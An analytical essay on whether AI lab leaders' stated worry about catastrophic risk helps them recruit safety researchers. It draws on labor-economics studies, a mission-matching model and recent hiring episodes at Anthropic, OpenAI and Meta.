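Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026), in *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, used records of real pay for Sweden's entire private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017. They recruited 300 people online to rate how environmentally sustainable 95 industries seemed, and counted the top fifth as highly sustainable. They then compared workers in the same detailed occupation and year. The main analysis used men because the Swedish military had tested their cognitive and other skills at enlistment, which let the study account for ability more directly than most studies can.

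Workers in the most sustainable industries earned about 8% less than similar workers elsewhere. In generic occupations, which exist in almost every industry, the pay gap was about 13%. Workers in more sustainable industries were more educated and scored higher on the skill tests, so a comparison that ignored skill would have understated the gap.

The pay gap fell to about 5% when Krueger and colleagues followed individuals who moved between greener and less green industries. It was also about 5% when they compared the same movers with each other at a single point in time, so the drop seems to come mostly from looking at a different group of people rather than from accounting for unmeasured ability. Workers who stay in one type of industry may care more about which type it is.

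Greener industries could also be more pleasant in other ways, though Krueger and colleagues found no sign that people in them worked shorter hours. Nor did wages grow fast enough to make up for the lower starting pay. Within narrowly defined industries, the firms with the best environmental ratings still paid about 4% less than the others. This is the closest comparison to the choice between AI labs, where a researcher compares employers in a single industry. But how skilled Swedish workers choose between firms isn't necessarily a good guide to how a researcher chooses when they think the choice of lab could affect human survival.

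### What happens when an employer advertises its values

A leader's public statements are more comparable to an employer's advertising than to its environmental record. Experiments can vary what job seekers hear about an employer while keeping the job and the budget the same.

Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, recruited people for short jobs on two online platforms. She told a randomly chosen group about the employer's social responsibility and recorded the pay workers would accept. In one experiment, the message lowered the pay workers asked for only slightly on average, but the best performers gave up the extra pay they would otherwise have requested. In the other experiment, workers who read the message asked for 44% less.

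Those effects are large, but the jobs were brief, and people may accept a pay cut more readily on a small task than on a salary that supports a family. The workers may also have had selfish reasons for accepting less. According to Columbia Business School's account of the research, people trust socially responsible firms more and expect better treatment from them. A safety researcher might likewise prefer a worried leader who seems less likely to cut the team's resources. That preference would still affect staffing through recruitment, but the effect would disappear if the leader cut them anyway.

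For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019) set up a firm and hired workers. In a sample of more than 1,100 job seekers, they found that advertising the work as socially oriented increased the number of applicants by 25%. They estimated that the firm would have needed to raise wages by about 36% to get a similar increase. The advertising also attracted workers who were more productive and did better work.

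This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether talking about a mission brings in recruits. But it counts applicants, and the comparison between labs is about staff. The effect of a leader's words on headcount depends on whether the lab has posts that it can't fill. Suppose a lab funds 80 safety posts and has 200 qualified applicants. A 25% increase would give it 250 applicants, but it would still hire 80 people, though those 80 might be better researchers. If the lab had only 60 qualified applicants, the same increase would give it 75 and let it fill 15 more posts.

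### Extra pay for work that people think is wrong

A lab whose leader isn't worried about AI risk may instead need to pay extra to attract people who disapprove of it. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) studied this effect in industries such as tobacco and weapons in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*. In Swiss labor data, industries that people rated as more immoral paid higher wages, even after adjusting for many differences between workers and jobs.

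They also created small labor markets in a laboratory, where participants stated the lowest wage they would accept for a task. One version of the job required a dishonest statement and an action that reduced donations to good causes. A neutral version involved almost identical work without the dishonesty or harm. Wages for the immoral job were persistently higher. Participants who had shown less aversion to acting immorally in a separate test were more likely to get that job, but no more likely to get the neutral one.

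Schneider and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out why the more scrupulous people avoided immoral jobs. They fixed the number of jobs, so refusing one would only leave it for someone else, and whoever took the job could pay to reduce the harm. People who cared only about the outcome should therefore have wanted the immoral job as much as a comparable job that did good. But those with stronger moral concerns were less willing to take it, apparently because they didn't want to be involved.

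Safety researchers face a similar choice. One who distrusts a lab's leader may think that the lab will build powerful AI anyway and that a careful person could do more good inside it. If researchers behave like these participants, some will still refuse to work there, and the lab will have to pay more or settle for fewer applicants. We can't estimate from the experiment how many would refuse, because the stakes were small and the task was plainly dishonest, whereas many researchers may see nothing wrong with working for a leader who is relaxed about catastrophe.

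### Meta's offers and Anthropic's refusal to match them

In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg tried to hire leading AI staff for Meta's new Superintelligence Labs. *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* (Jackson, 2025) refers to pay packages worth more than a billion dollars. Dario Amodei said on a podcast that Anthropic would not match Meta's offers because that would compromise its principles of fairness. He objected to paying one person ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague just because Zuckerberg had picked that person's name.

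Amodei said that several employees had turned Meta down and that some "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg." He thought Meta was trying to buy alignment with the mission, which "cannot be bought." But at least two engineers, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, reportedly left for Meta.

In Rosen's terms, Meta was raising *d* to see who would still stay. Anthropic pays similar people similarly, much like the single salary in the five-researcher example, where the keenest staff value the mission at much more than the discount. A rival's offer large enough to win over the marginal worker would not win over everyone. By refusing to match those offers, Anthropic accepted that it might lose the people who cared least about its mission or had the largest offers.

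However, these refusals don't show how much pay the employees would give up for the mission. Measuring that would require knowing how much Meta offered each person and what that person expected to earn at Anthropic. Someone who wouldn't talk to Zuckerberg may never have received a figure. The employees who stayed might also have preferred Anthropic's models or colleagues, or expected its shares to rise. Jackson notes that Meta had a reputation for underperforming models as well as for privacy violations and explicit chatbots. Meta may have had to pay extra for all of these reasons, and the public accounts don't show how much each one mattered. Amodei also had an interest in telling investors and applicants that his staff wouldn't leave for more money.

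Retention figures have the same weakness. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, according to Jackson. The rate was 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Google DeepMind's rate is close to Anthropic's even though its leader is less outspoken about slowing down. The figures also cover all staff, so they don't show whether safety researchers were more likely to stay than engineers.

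### A safety post listed at $555,000

In December 2025, OpenAI listed a safety job, "head of preparedness," with a base salary of up to $555,000. The work included making sure that OpenAI developed and deployed its systems safely and prepared for the risks they posed. In February 2026, Sam Altman announced that he had hired Dylan Scandinaro, previously listed as a member of an AI safety team at Anthropic, for the job, as Tang (2026) reported in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*.

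Tang's article doesn't give Scandinaro's old salary or the one he accepted, so we can't tell whether OpenAI paid him a compensating differential, meaning a premium for leaving a lab with a more worried leader. The listed figure is the top of a range and covers only base pay, not any shares. He may also have moved because the job was senior, or because he thought he could reduce more risk at OpenAI. A researcher who cares most about results might well choose the lab that worries them most.

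Going by the Swedish results, a discount of 5% to 10% on $555,000 would be about $28,000 to $56,000 a year. That would be hard to detect when pay differences due to seniority and shares can be many times larger. Jackson reports that Microsoft offered top engineers salaries above $400,000 and nearly $2 million in stock on joining. A 10% difference between two such stock packages would be about $200,000.

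Job listings can show the salary range for a safety role, but not what a researcher gave up to take it. Measuring that would require the salary and shares in both the offer the researcher accepted and the ones they rejected, and labs don't publish individual offers. The most useful evidence would be a version of Stern's study with safety researchers who had offers from two or more labs at once. They could share their offer letters in confidence with an economist, who would publish only the average difference between offers. Even a few dozen researchers would be more informative than average pay at each lab, because comparing offers made to the same person holds ability constant.

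### Whether joining Anthropic was a sacrifice

Shares are an important and uncertain part of pay at a young company. Employees usually earn them gradually, a process called vesting, and may be unable to sell them for years. The shares can be worthless if the company fails, but if it succeeds, someone who accepted a lower salary may end up much richer than a colleague who refused one.

Whether Anthropic's early recruits made a financial sacrifice depends on the pay they could expect when they joined, and the company's later success makes that easy to misjudge. In November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz told his readers that Anthropic was listing on the stock market that day, which would give employees' shares a public price.

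A hypothetical researcher has two job offers. A startup with a mission offers $300,000 a year in cash, plus shares that will be worth $10 million after four years if the company succeeds and nothing if it fails. A rival offers $600,000 a year in cash. The table gives the expected value of the startup's offer for different estimates of the company's chance of success.

| Researcher's estimate of the chance of success | Expected value of shares per year | Startup's expected pay per year | Difference from the rival's offer |
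|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $125,000 | $425,000 | −$175,000 |
| 10% | $250,000 | $550,000 | −$50,000 |
| 12% | $300,000 | $600,000 | 0 |
| 20% | $500,000 | $800,000 | +$200,000 |

If the startup succeeds, all of these researchers receive the equivalent of $2.8 million a year, so in hindsight none of them seems to have sacrificed anything. But when they chose the job, a researcher who put the chance of success at 5% gave up $175,000 a year in expected pay, while one who put it at 20% took the job with the higher expected pay. Most people also dislike risking a large part of their income, so even the second researcher might have valued the cash more.

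Someone who thinks AI will soon be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe probably also thinks the companies building it could become very valuable. They would then see a safety-focused startup's mission as more important and expect its shares to be worth more. Researchers who fear AI could therefore gather at such a startup partly because they are the most optimistic about its finances. But someone who expects a catastrophe within a few years has less reason to care about shares that pay out later.

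How much pay a researcher gives up also depends on when they joined. The Information reported that Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 in a year, by the end of which it had raised more than $7 billion. By early 2026 its staff had grown at least fivefold again, so at least four-fifths of them had joined after that year. Because the company already had billions of dollars in funding, they ran a smaller risk of ending up with nothing than the founders had. But shares in a more valuable company usually have less room to multiply in value, and some recruits may have turned down equally promising shares at OpenAI.

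For most of Anthropic's staff, refusing to join Meta isn't enough evidence of a large financial sacrifice. Such a sacrifice is more plausible for the earliest recruits, whose shares might have become worthless, though it still depends on what other employers had offered them. Their later wealth doesn't count against it.

People who leave just before a payout are a better test, because they know roughly what they are giving up. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic shortly before his equity there would have begun to vest, with a stock market listing approaching. Mowshowitz also mentions in his newsletter that Coxon pledged to donate his equity. That may mean Anthropic shares he kept after all, or shares in OpenAI, where he had worked before. Either way, he seems to have put little weight on the money. But he was leaving a leader who worried about AI risk, so his case doesn't show someone accepting less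 pay to work for one.

The listing should make future offers easier to compare, because shares with a market price have a known value on the day a lab offers them. It could also lead employees who can sell their shares to accept a larger pay cut for a mission, at Anthropic or anywhere else. Rosen's point about high earners implies that people with more money will give up more pay for work they believe in. Employees may not get the cash at once, though. The Information reported that Anthropic was considering an unusual plan for employee stock sales after it went public.

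## How mission-driven workers and employers match

Researchers who share a lab's aims may accept lower pay and work harder, which gives the lab a reason to look for people who agree with it. Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, modeled this kind of hiring with schools, charities and public agencies in mind. In their model, employers and workers with the same mission match with each other, and each pair gets more done than a mismatched pair would.

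### How a shared mission replaces part of a bonus

In the model, an employer hires one worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. The mission is anything about the project that makes some people value its success for reasons other than money. It can be the work itself, the way the organization does it, or the character of the person in charge, so it could include a lab leader's fear of catastrophe. A motivated agent is a worker who gains something besides pay when the employer's mission succeeds.

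The model uses four quantities:

- π is what success is worth to the employer.
- θ is what success is worth to the worker, apart from pay. It is higher when the worker and employer share a mission, and zero for a worker who cares only about money.
- b is the bonus the worker gets if the project succeeds.
- e is the worker's effort, which equals the probability of success.

The worker also gets a fixed wage, w, whether or not the project succeeds. Effort costs the worker e²/2, so each extra bit of effort is harder than the last. The employer can't observe effort and can reward only success. The worker's expected gain is therefore:

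w + e(b + θ) − e²/2

A little more effort brings the worker an extra b + θ for each unit of added probability, and costs an extra e. The worker keeps trying harder until the two are equal:

e = b + θ

The employer keeps π − b when the project succeeds, which happens with probability b + θ. Its expected gain is:

(π − b)(b + θ) − w

Raising the bonus slightly makes success more likely, which gains the employer π − b per unit. But it also means paying more whenever the project succeeds, which costs b + θ per unit. The best bonus makes these equal, so π − b = b + θ. Solving for b, and then putting the answer into the equation for effort, gives:

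b = (π − θ)/2

e = (π + θ)/2

Suppose success is worth 0.8 to the employer. The table compares a matched worker, for whom θ is 0.4, with an unmatched worker who gets nothing from the mission.

| | Matched worker (θ = 0.4) | Unmatched worker (θ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for success | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Effort, or chance of success | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Employer's expected gain, before paying the fixed wage | 0.36 | 0.16 |
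| Worker's expected gain, apart from the fixed wage | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The matched worker exerts 50% more effort for half the bonus, and both worker and employer are better off. Either worker would try harder for a larger bonus, but the employer with the unmatched worker pays a larger one because it has no shared mission to rely on. A comparison of the two employers could therefore wrongly suggest that larger bonuses reduce effort.

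These formulas hold only if θ is no larger than π. Otherwise the bonus formula gives a negative number, so the employer pays no bonus and the worker's effort is just θ. If the worker has a better offer, worth u, the employer has to raise the bonus to √(2(u − w)) − θ. The fixed wage must also be low enough for the employer to gain from hiring, which here means below 0.16 for the unmatched worker.

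Effort is a probability, so it can't exceed 1. Besley and Ghatak assume that π + θ is less than 1 to ensure this. The matched worker in the example breaks that assumption, because 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. But effort under the best bonus is half that sum, or 0.6, so the results in the table still hold.

The model gives each employer one worker, so it covers effort and who works where, but doesn't predict how many people a lab will hire. If matching affects safety researchers as it does the workers in the table, two safety teams of the same size could do very different amounts of work, which a comparison of headcounts would miss.

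### Stuffing envelopes for Obama and Romney

It is hard to tell from employment records whether a shared mission makes people work harder, because hard workers might prefer employers with missions. Carpenter and Gong (2013), in *Motivating Agents*, avoided this problem by assigning people to missions at random during the 2012 US presidential election.

In September 2012, the researchers surveyed students about their political views and how strongly they held them. About two weeks later, they began bringing students in for paid clerical work. Each student first stuffed fundraising letters for the college, so the researchers could measure their skill at the task. The students then stuffed and addressed letters to independent voters in Ohio for either Barack Obama's or Mitt Romney's campaign. The researchers randomly assigned each student to a campaign and to either a flat wage alone or a flat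 wage plus $0.50 or $1.00 per letter.

Students working for the candidate they preferred completed 72% more letters than mismatched students. They were more likely to do any work at all, and those who worked did more. Carpenter and Gong also compared both groups with students who had no strong preference. Mismatched students produced 43% less than this neutral group. Matched students produced more than the neutral group, but by a smaller margin: 23% according to the paper's introduction, or 27% according to its summary.

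Paying by the letter raised output by 13% among matched students and 86% among mismatched ones. It made up more than two-thirds of the output lost to a bad match. This supports the idea that pay can substitute for a shared mission. In the model, a mismatched worker gets little or nothing from the mission, but in the experiment, students working for the candidate they opposed behaved as though success would hurt them, which corresponds to a negative θ. A lab with an unworried leader may therefore lose more by hiring safety researchers who resent its approach than by hiring people who don't care what the leader thinks.

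A lab would also find it harder than a campaign to make up for a bad match with bonuses, because insights into how to control an AI system can't be counted the way letters can. The students' task was also brief and routine, and the earlier experiments Carpenter and Gong describe, in which people's work earned money for charity, generally found smaller effects. However, the main results held in the 2016 journal version.

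The students couldn't choose their campaign, so the experiment provides a reason for sorting but no evidence that it happens. *Polarizing Corporations*, by Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues, provides some evidence from a field experiment with Brazil's largest job platform. Job seekers on average preferred firms with better environmental, social and governance practices, but the preference varied widely and was strongest among highly educated, white and politically liberal people. Safety researchers are highly educated too, but that is weak evidence of how much they care about a leader's views on catastrophe.

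### Why like-minded pairs stay together

A match is stable if no employer and worker could both do better by leaving their current partners and making a deal with each other. Besley and Ghatak prove that in their model, matches are stable only when employers and workers have the same mission.

The two invented labs from earlier can show why. Suppose Alder's mission is caution, Birch's is speed, and each lab needs one researcher. One candidate cares about caution and the other about speed. Each candidate values success at 0.4 in the lab that shares their mission and at zero in the other. Success is worth 0.8 to either lab, and the fixed wage is zero.

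If the cautious researcher works at Birch and the other at Alder, each researcher gains 0.08 and each lab gains 0.16. This arrangement won't last, because Alder and the cautious researcher could make a deal that gives Alder 0.36 and the researcher 0.18. Birch can't keep the cautious researcher by offering a bigger bonus. Even if it offered the full 0.8 that success is worth, leaving nothing for itself, the researcher would gain only 0.32. Alder could match that gain with a bonus of 0.4 and still keep 0.32 for itself.

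The proof assumes that everyone knows everyone else's mission, and that there are as many motivated workers of each kind as employers who share their mission. Real labs don't fit these assumptions as neatly. If 100 researchers care about caution and Alder has only 80 posts, the other 20 have to work somewhere else. Some may go to Birch, so finding worried researchers at a lab with an unworried leader doesn't rule out strong sorting.

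Matching also makes an organization harder to change. A mission-driven employer gains from an innovation only if the innovation raises π + θ, the combined value of success to employer and worker. Suppose a new product would raise π from 0.8 to 0.9 but lower a matched worker's θ from 0.4 to 0.2. The employer's expected gain would fall from 0.36 to about 0.30, so it would reject the product. An employer whose worker cared only about money would accept it, because its gain would rise from 0.16 to about 0.20.

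Besley and Ghatak offer this as one reason public bureaucracies seem to resist innovation. Worried staff at an AI lab might welcome that resistance if the product were dangerous. But it would also hinder a useful change that staff disliked, such as a switch to a safety method they distrusted.

### Whether a mission attracts the ablest researchers

Besley and Ghatak mostly treat workers as equally able, but labs compete hardest for the strongest researchers. *Competition and Screening with Skilled and Motivated Workers* (Barigozzi and Burani, 2014) models a mission-oriented firm and a profit-oriented firm competing for a worker whose ability and motivation neither firm can see. If one firm has much better technology, only that firm hires. If their technologies are closer, motivated workers join the mission-oriented firm and unmotivated workers join the other, regardless of ability.

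That result depends on motivated workers enjoying their own contribution to the mission. *Competition for Talent when Firms' Mission Matters* (2019), by the same economists, assumes instead that workers enjoy belonging to a mission-oriented organization however much they produce. The more motivated workers still choose it, but ability now also affects which firm workers choose. If the mission-oriented firm has a competitive disadvantage, such as weaker technology, it attracts a smaller share of the high-ability workers than of the low-ability ones. If it has an advantage, it attracts a larger share of the high-ability workers, and it may even pay more than its rival because its staff are more able.

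The mission-oriented firm in the 2019 model is a non-profit, though Barigozzi and Burani say the results could also apply to profit-driven firms with social commitments. For a lab like Anthropic, strong recruits aren't good evidence that the mission attracts people, since good AI models attract able people too. If its models fell behind, the theory predicts that it would lose more of its ablest staff while keeping the most committed. Staff changes after a bad year would therefore be better evidence of the mission's effect than hiring during a good year.

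A company can also choose its mission partly to attract staff. *Workers' Motivation and Quality of Services in Mission-Driven Sectors*, by Barigozzi, Canta and Cremer, models two organizations that each decide whether to be mission-oriented. Being mission-oriented raises an organization's unit costs but brings in better-motivated workers, and both, one or neither may choose it, depending on the circumstances. By the same logic, a lab leader with no fear of catastrophe might adopt a safety mission because it makes hiring easier.

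### How colleagues come to share beliefs

Two lab leaders who profess equal concern about a catastrophe would appeal to different researchers if they disagreed about how to prevent it. One might favor more testing, while the other might want to build powerful AI before a careless rival does.

In *Organizational Beliefs and Managerial Vision*, Van den Steen (2001) studied firms whose members disagree in this way. He defined a manager's vision as a very strong belief about the right course for the firm. In his model, employees' motivation and satisfaction depend on how well their beliefs fit that vision, so the vision affects who works at the firm.

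Suppose one researcher thinks more testing has a 60% chance of preventing a catastrophe and racing ahead has a 20% chance, while another thinks the same with the two odds reversed. Each expects their work to be three times as likely to succeed under a leader who shares their view than under one who holds the other view. They would choose different labs even if they cared equally about preventing a catastrophe and had no loyalty to either leader.

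In *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)* (2010), Van den Steen explains how beliefs within a firm become more alike, which can create a shared culture without anyone intending it. Managers hire people who agree with them, and workers choose managers they agree with. Once hired, employees also learn together from work that the manager directs.

These processes make surveys of lab staff hard to interpret. If 90% of Alder's safety staff expected a catastrophe, compared with 40% of Birch's, some of the difference might come from researchers' choices. But Alder's managers might also have rejected applicants who weren't worried, and some staff might have become worried after joining. Asking people for their views before they start work would remove the effect of learning on the job. Separating researchers' choices from managers' choices would also require the views of applicants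 the labs rejected.

Van den Steen expects agreement to be closest among the employees who matter most to a firm. He also expects closer agreement at long-established, successful firms whose managers hold strong views and whose staff make big decisions. He suggests that success may produce a strong culture, though observers tend to assume the reverse. Agreement among Anthropic's staff could therefore partly result from the company's success.

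His model also shows how culture can persist despite turnover. After a lab changes leaders, its staff may still reflect the previous leader's views. Researchers who joined Google DeepMind because of Demis Hassabis, for instance, didn't necessarily leave when he gave up day-to-day control. A rating of the current leader's concern could then leave out the leader who attracted them.

### What an applicant can see

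Someone considering a job at an AI lab can read its leader's essays and its published safety policies. They can find out whether the lab has ever delayed a product and what laws it supports. They usually can't see how the lab divides its computing power between teams, or predict what the leader will do when safety and revenue conflict.

A leader's statements about risk are weak evidence of her beliefs, because a leader who isn't worried can say the same things. A commitment that costs the lab money can be more informative. Suppose a lab would attract better recruits, worth $50 million to it, if applicants believed its leader was worried about catastrophe. Delaying a product for three months would convince them, but would cost $80 million in revenue. A worried leader values the resulting reduction in risk at $40 million, so she gains $10 million by delaying. A leader who isn't worried places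 no value on that reduction, so he would lose $30 million and won't delay.

In general, a commitment separates the two kinds of leader when:

net cost to a worried leader < value of applicants' belief < cost to an unworried leader

A speech fails this test because either leader could give one without losing anything. A delay can also fail. If applicants' belief were worth $100 million to each leader, both would delay their products, and applicants would learn nothing from it. A leader may also delay for another reason. Meta's delay of Muse, for instance, is weak evidence that Mark Zuckerberg fears catastrophe, because he treats safety mainly as a product matter.

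Statements that are easy to make can still be informative, because a leader who misleads recruits about his beliefs ends up with mismatched staff, who may work less willingly, complain in public or leave. A leader who expects such trouble and isn't worried about AI risk might prefer to be honest about that and hire people who don't mind. How informative a statement is depends on how quickly staff would discover that it was false.

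A lab may also gain by committing to a mission that differs slightly from its leader's ideal. Besley and Ghatak place missions on a scale from 0 to 1, and an employer or worker loses half the square of the distance between the chosen mission and their ideal. Suppose 0 means maximum caution and 1 means maximum speed, and the lab's ideal is 0.8 while the researcher's is 0.2. The lab values success at 0.8 when the mission matches its own ideal, and the researcher values success at 0.4 when the mission matches theirs.

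| Mission the lab chooses | Value of success to the lab | Value of success to the researcher | Effort | Lab's expected gain, before the fixed wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, the lab's ideal | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 0.5, halfway | 0.755 | 0.355 | 0.555 | 0.31 |

The compromise on the mission is better for the lab because the researcher works harder for a smaller bonus. But it only works if the researcher believes the lab will keep its promise. If the contract can't specify the mission, the lab will choose the mission it prefers after hiring, and a researcher who foresees this will ignore the promise.

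Non-profit status and a board of trustees can make such a promise more credible. Anthropic has a body of this kind, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A commenter on a post by the researcher Joe Carlsmith believed that, as of November 2024, the trust controlled three of the company's five board seats, which would prevent investors alone from firing Dario Amodei. The commenter also thought that a large enough majority of voting shareholders could change the trust's structure and then replace the board. Published policies can change too, as Anthropic's safety policy has.

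Applicants sometimes learn about conduct that a lab hadn't meant to publicize. In late 2026, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, criticized Anthropic for privately promoting a draft federal law on AI. Under the leaked draft, the federal government could halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary convinced a single court in Washington that the danger was imminent, and the order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin found Anthropic's position strange because its chief executive puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%.

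The draft is still ambiguous evidence about Amodei's beliefs. As Wiblin acknowledges, some members of the Trump administration were very hostile to Anthropic, so the company had reason to limit federal power over it even if its leaders sincerely feared AI. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better and blamed poor communication. Applicants who already trusted him could accept that explanation, but others could take the draft as proof that his public concern had limits.

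### Choosing a lab for results

So far, this section has assumed that researchers want to work for people who agree with them. But a researcher who cares only about preventing a catastrophe might prefer a lab with an unworried leader, where they might do work that nobody else would do. Labs with worried leaders already attract many safety researchers, so one more may add little there.

Suppose a researcher has offers from Alder and Birch. Her work would be worth 100 units of risk reduction at Alder, where the runner-up for the job would achieve 90. Birch would use only half of what she produced, so her work there would be worth 50. If nobody else would accept the Birch job, the totals are:

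- If she joins Alder: 100 at Alder and 0 at Birch, for a total of 100.
- If she joins Birch: 90 at Alder, from the runner-up, and 50 at Birch, for a total of 140.

She does more good at Birch, even though her work has half as much effect there. She would still choose Alder if she valued working for a like-minded leader more than the extra 40 units.

The answer changes if the runner-up would take the Birch job. If she joined Alder, the runner-up would contribute 45 at Birch, for a total of 145, compared with 140 if she joined Birch herself. So the argument for working at a less concerned lab depends on other capable people being unwilling to go there.

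It also depends on how many people follow the same reasoning. Imagine 100 researchers who care only about results, with enough posts for all of them at either lab. Suppose that one more researcher at a lab with n safety staff reduces risk by s × r / n. Here s is how well the lab supports safety work, r is how much of the danger comes from that lab, and dividing by n means that each additional person achieves less than the last. Researchers go wherever they would add the most, until an extra person would add the same at both labs. If s and r are both 1 at Alder, the result is:

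Birch's safety staff / Alder's safety staff = s × r at Birch

| Birch's support for safety work | Danger from Birch | Alder's safety staff | Birch's safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 67 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 77 | 23 |

The usual sorting reverses when s × r is greater than 1, as in the third row, because Birch's danger then outweighs its poor support for safety work. In the last row, Birch is three times as dangerous as Alder, but it supports safety work so poorly that most researchers avoid it.

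In the first row, Alder gets twice as many safety staff as Birch even though no researcher cares about agreeing with the leader. Researchers prefer Alder because they expect it to act on their work. So when a researcher leaves for a lab with a more worried leader, it isn't possible to tell from the move whether they wanted a leader who agreed with them or a lab that would act on their work. Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic fits either motive.

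The reversal can't happen if Birch funds too few posts. In the third row, 60 researchers want to work at Birch, but if its leader pays for only 20, the other 40 must go elsewhere. So when an unworried leader doesn't want safety staff, results-minded researchers can appear to prefer his rival.

Some researchers may also refuse to work at Birch on principle, just as the scrupulous participants in Schneider and colleagues' experiment avoided immoral jobs. Fortune (2024) suggested that engineers might avoid labs they consider reckless because they fear being blamed for harmful AI. Both motives would keep worried researchers away from the labs this argument predicts they would join.

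### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, gave an unusually full account of his choice of employer. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a funder of work on AI risk, where he came to lead a team that examined how dangerous advanced AI might be. His new job at Anthropic was to help design Claude's constitution, which sets out how the company wants the model to behave.

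His main reason was that he thought working at Anthropic might be the best way for him to help the world through the arrival of advanced AI, though he wasn't confident. Work on the constitution seemed important and suited his background. He also expected to learn how AI development works in practice, after years of writing about it from the outside.

Carlsmith took seriously an objection to the job itself, that better instructions won't help much if most of the danger comes from AI systems that ignore them. He replied that a system could also cause a catastrophe while following its instructions, and that the content of the instructions may affect how well a lab can get a model to obey them.

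Agreement also mattered to him. He was more comfortable joining Anthropic than he would have been joining some of its competitors, because he preferred its attitude to safety. But he described himself as substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical leader or employee there. He put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and thought Anthropic itself might be the cause.

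Carlsmith isn't a perfect match in Besley and Ghatak's sense. He chose a lab whose leaders were less worried than he was, but whose outlook was closer to his than that of some alternatives. A leader may therefore attract researchers simply by professing more concern than rival leaders do. The recruitment effect would then depend on what other leaders say, and no leader would gain an advantage if all sounded equally worried.

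He joined Anthropic from a funder, so his move did not take staff from another lab. It increased the number of safety staff only if that count includes people who write a model's constitution.

Carlsmith also responded to the view that nobody worried about AI should work at a company building it. One argument for this view is that such companies do more harm than good by speeding up a dangerous race. Carlsmith thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, but he was less sure than he would have liked. He didn't think the question settled where he should work, because a person can do good inside a harmful organization. He said he knew people doing so at institutions he considered worse than Anthropic.

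Other critics believe restraining AI development should be the priority, and that outsiders can do this better because companies have strong incentives to resist restraint. Carlsmith supports restraint. He wrote that in a wiser and better-coordinated world, no company would be allowed to build superintelligence with current knowledge. But he thinks a pause would be useful partly because it gives people time to learn how to make AI safe, so somebody has to do that research. Labs can also strengthen the case for restraint by sharing credible evidence of danger.

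The objection closest to the Alder and Birch example is that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent. Concentrating people there could encourage groupthink and make them reluctant to criticize the company, and some would be more useful elsewhere. Carlsmith accepted that he was adding to the problem, but argued that this particular job was better for him at Anthropic than anywhere else. That argument wouldn't work for a researcher whose skills were equally useful at several labs, such as someone who tests models for dangerous abilities.

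He also recognized that joining could change his beliefs and what he said. He planned to keep in touch with people who held other views, but didn't rule out coming to agree with his new colleagues through the joint learning that Van den Steen describes. He could write freely about AI in general but needed Anthropic's approval to write about his work there. He intended to arrange his finances so he could afford to leave.

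Carlsmith's account is more candid than a typical announcement of a new job, since he says his new employer might help cause human extinction. He showed it to communications staff at both organizations before publishing it, although he said he was speaking only for himself. It's also impossible to tell from one person's account how common his reasons are, especially when few safety researchers have spent years writing about the subject in public, as he has.

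Wiblin urges worried lab staff to object loudly when their company does something wrong, and sometimes to resign and speak publicly. He thinks this works partly because many employees want to do the right thing, and partly because companies fear they will struggle to hire and keep people who see them as "the bad guys."

Safety researchers' influence over lab leaders depends on the researchers caring whom they work for. A leader has little reason to listen to researchers who think the work is too important to ever leave, or to worry about losing applicants who would join any lab where they could reduce risk. Researchers who insist on a leader they trust may leave the most dangerous labs short of safety staff, but they also give those labs' leaders a reason to become more trustworthy.

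## The OpenAI staff who left to found Anthropic

In December 2020, Dario Amodei resigned as OpenAI's vice president of research, and several colleagues left with him to start Anthropic. Most of these colleagues had been building models or working on policy, and nobody moved directly from OpenAI's main alignment team to Anthropic. The split is therefore not strong evidence that researchers who worry about AI risk choose to work for leaders who share that worry.

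### Who left and when

Seven people announced they were resigning at an OpenAI staff meeting held by video that December. OpenAI immediately removed them from the call and shut off their email and Slack accounts, according to 量子位's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026), a Chinese summary of Kevin Roose's reporting in The Atlantic. The seven had already used a secret Slack group to discuss which researchers to take, where to find money and how many computing chips they would need.

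On 29 December, OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a new project. Others left over the next two months. Nicholas Joseph left in January 2021 and Amanda Askell in February, according to their LinkedIn profiles.

Later accounts disagree about the size of the group. Exame's *Os dissidentes do ChatGPT* counts nine people. Mint's *'Why argue with someone you don't trust?'* counts Amodei, his sister Daniela and nine others, for a total of eleven. *Anthropic*, by Guo, Ao and colleagues, counts fifteen, including researchers who "eventually" left to join. Different cutoff dates probably explain much of the disagreement.

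### What they had worked on

Public profiles and the recollections of people in the field give a rough idea of what thirteen of them did at OpenAI. The table sorts them by their last job there.

| Main work at OpenAI | People | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | Chris Olah, Tom Henighan | 2 |
| Overseeing the safety and policy teams | Daniela Amodei | 1 |
| Policy | Jack Clark, Amanda Askell, Danny Hernandez | 3 |
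| Building models and studying how they improve with size | Dario Amodei, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan, Benjamin Mann | 5 |
| Unclear | Nicholas Joseph, Kamal Ndousse | 2 |

Only two of the thirteen, or 15%, clearly did technical safety research. Counting Daniela Amodei raises the share to 23%, and counting the policy staff raises it to 46%.

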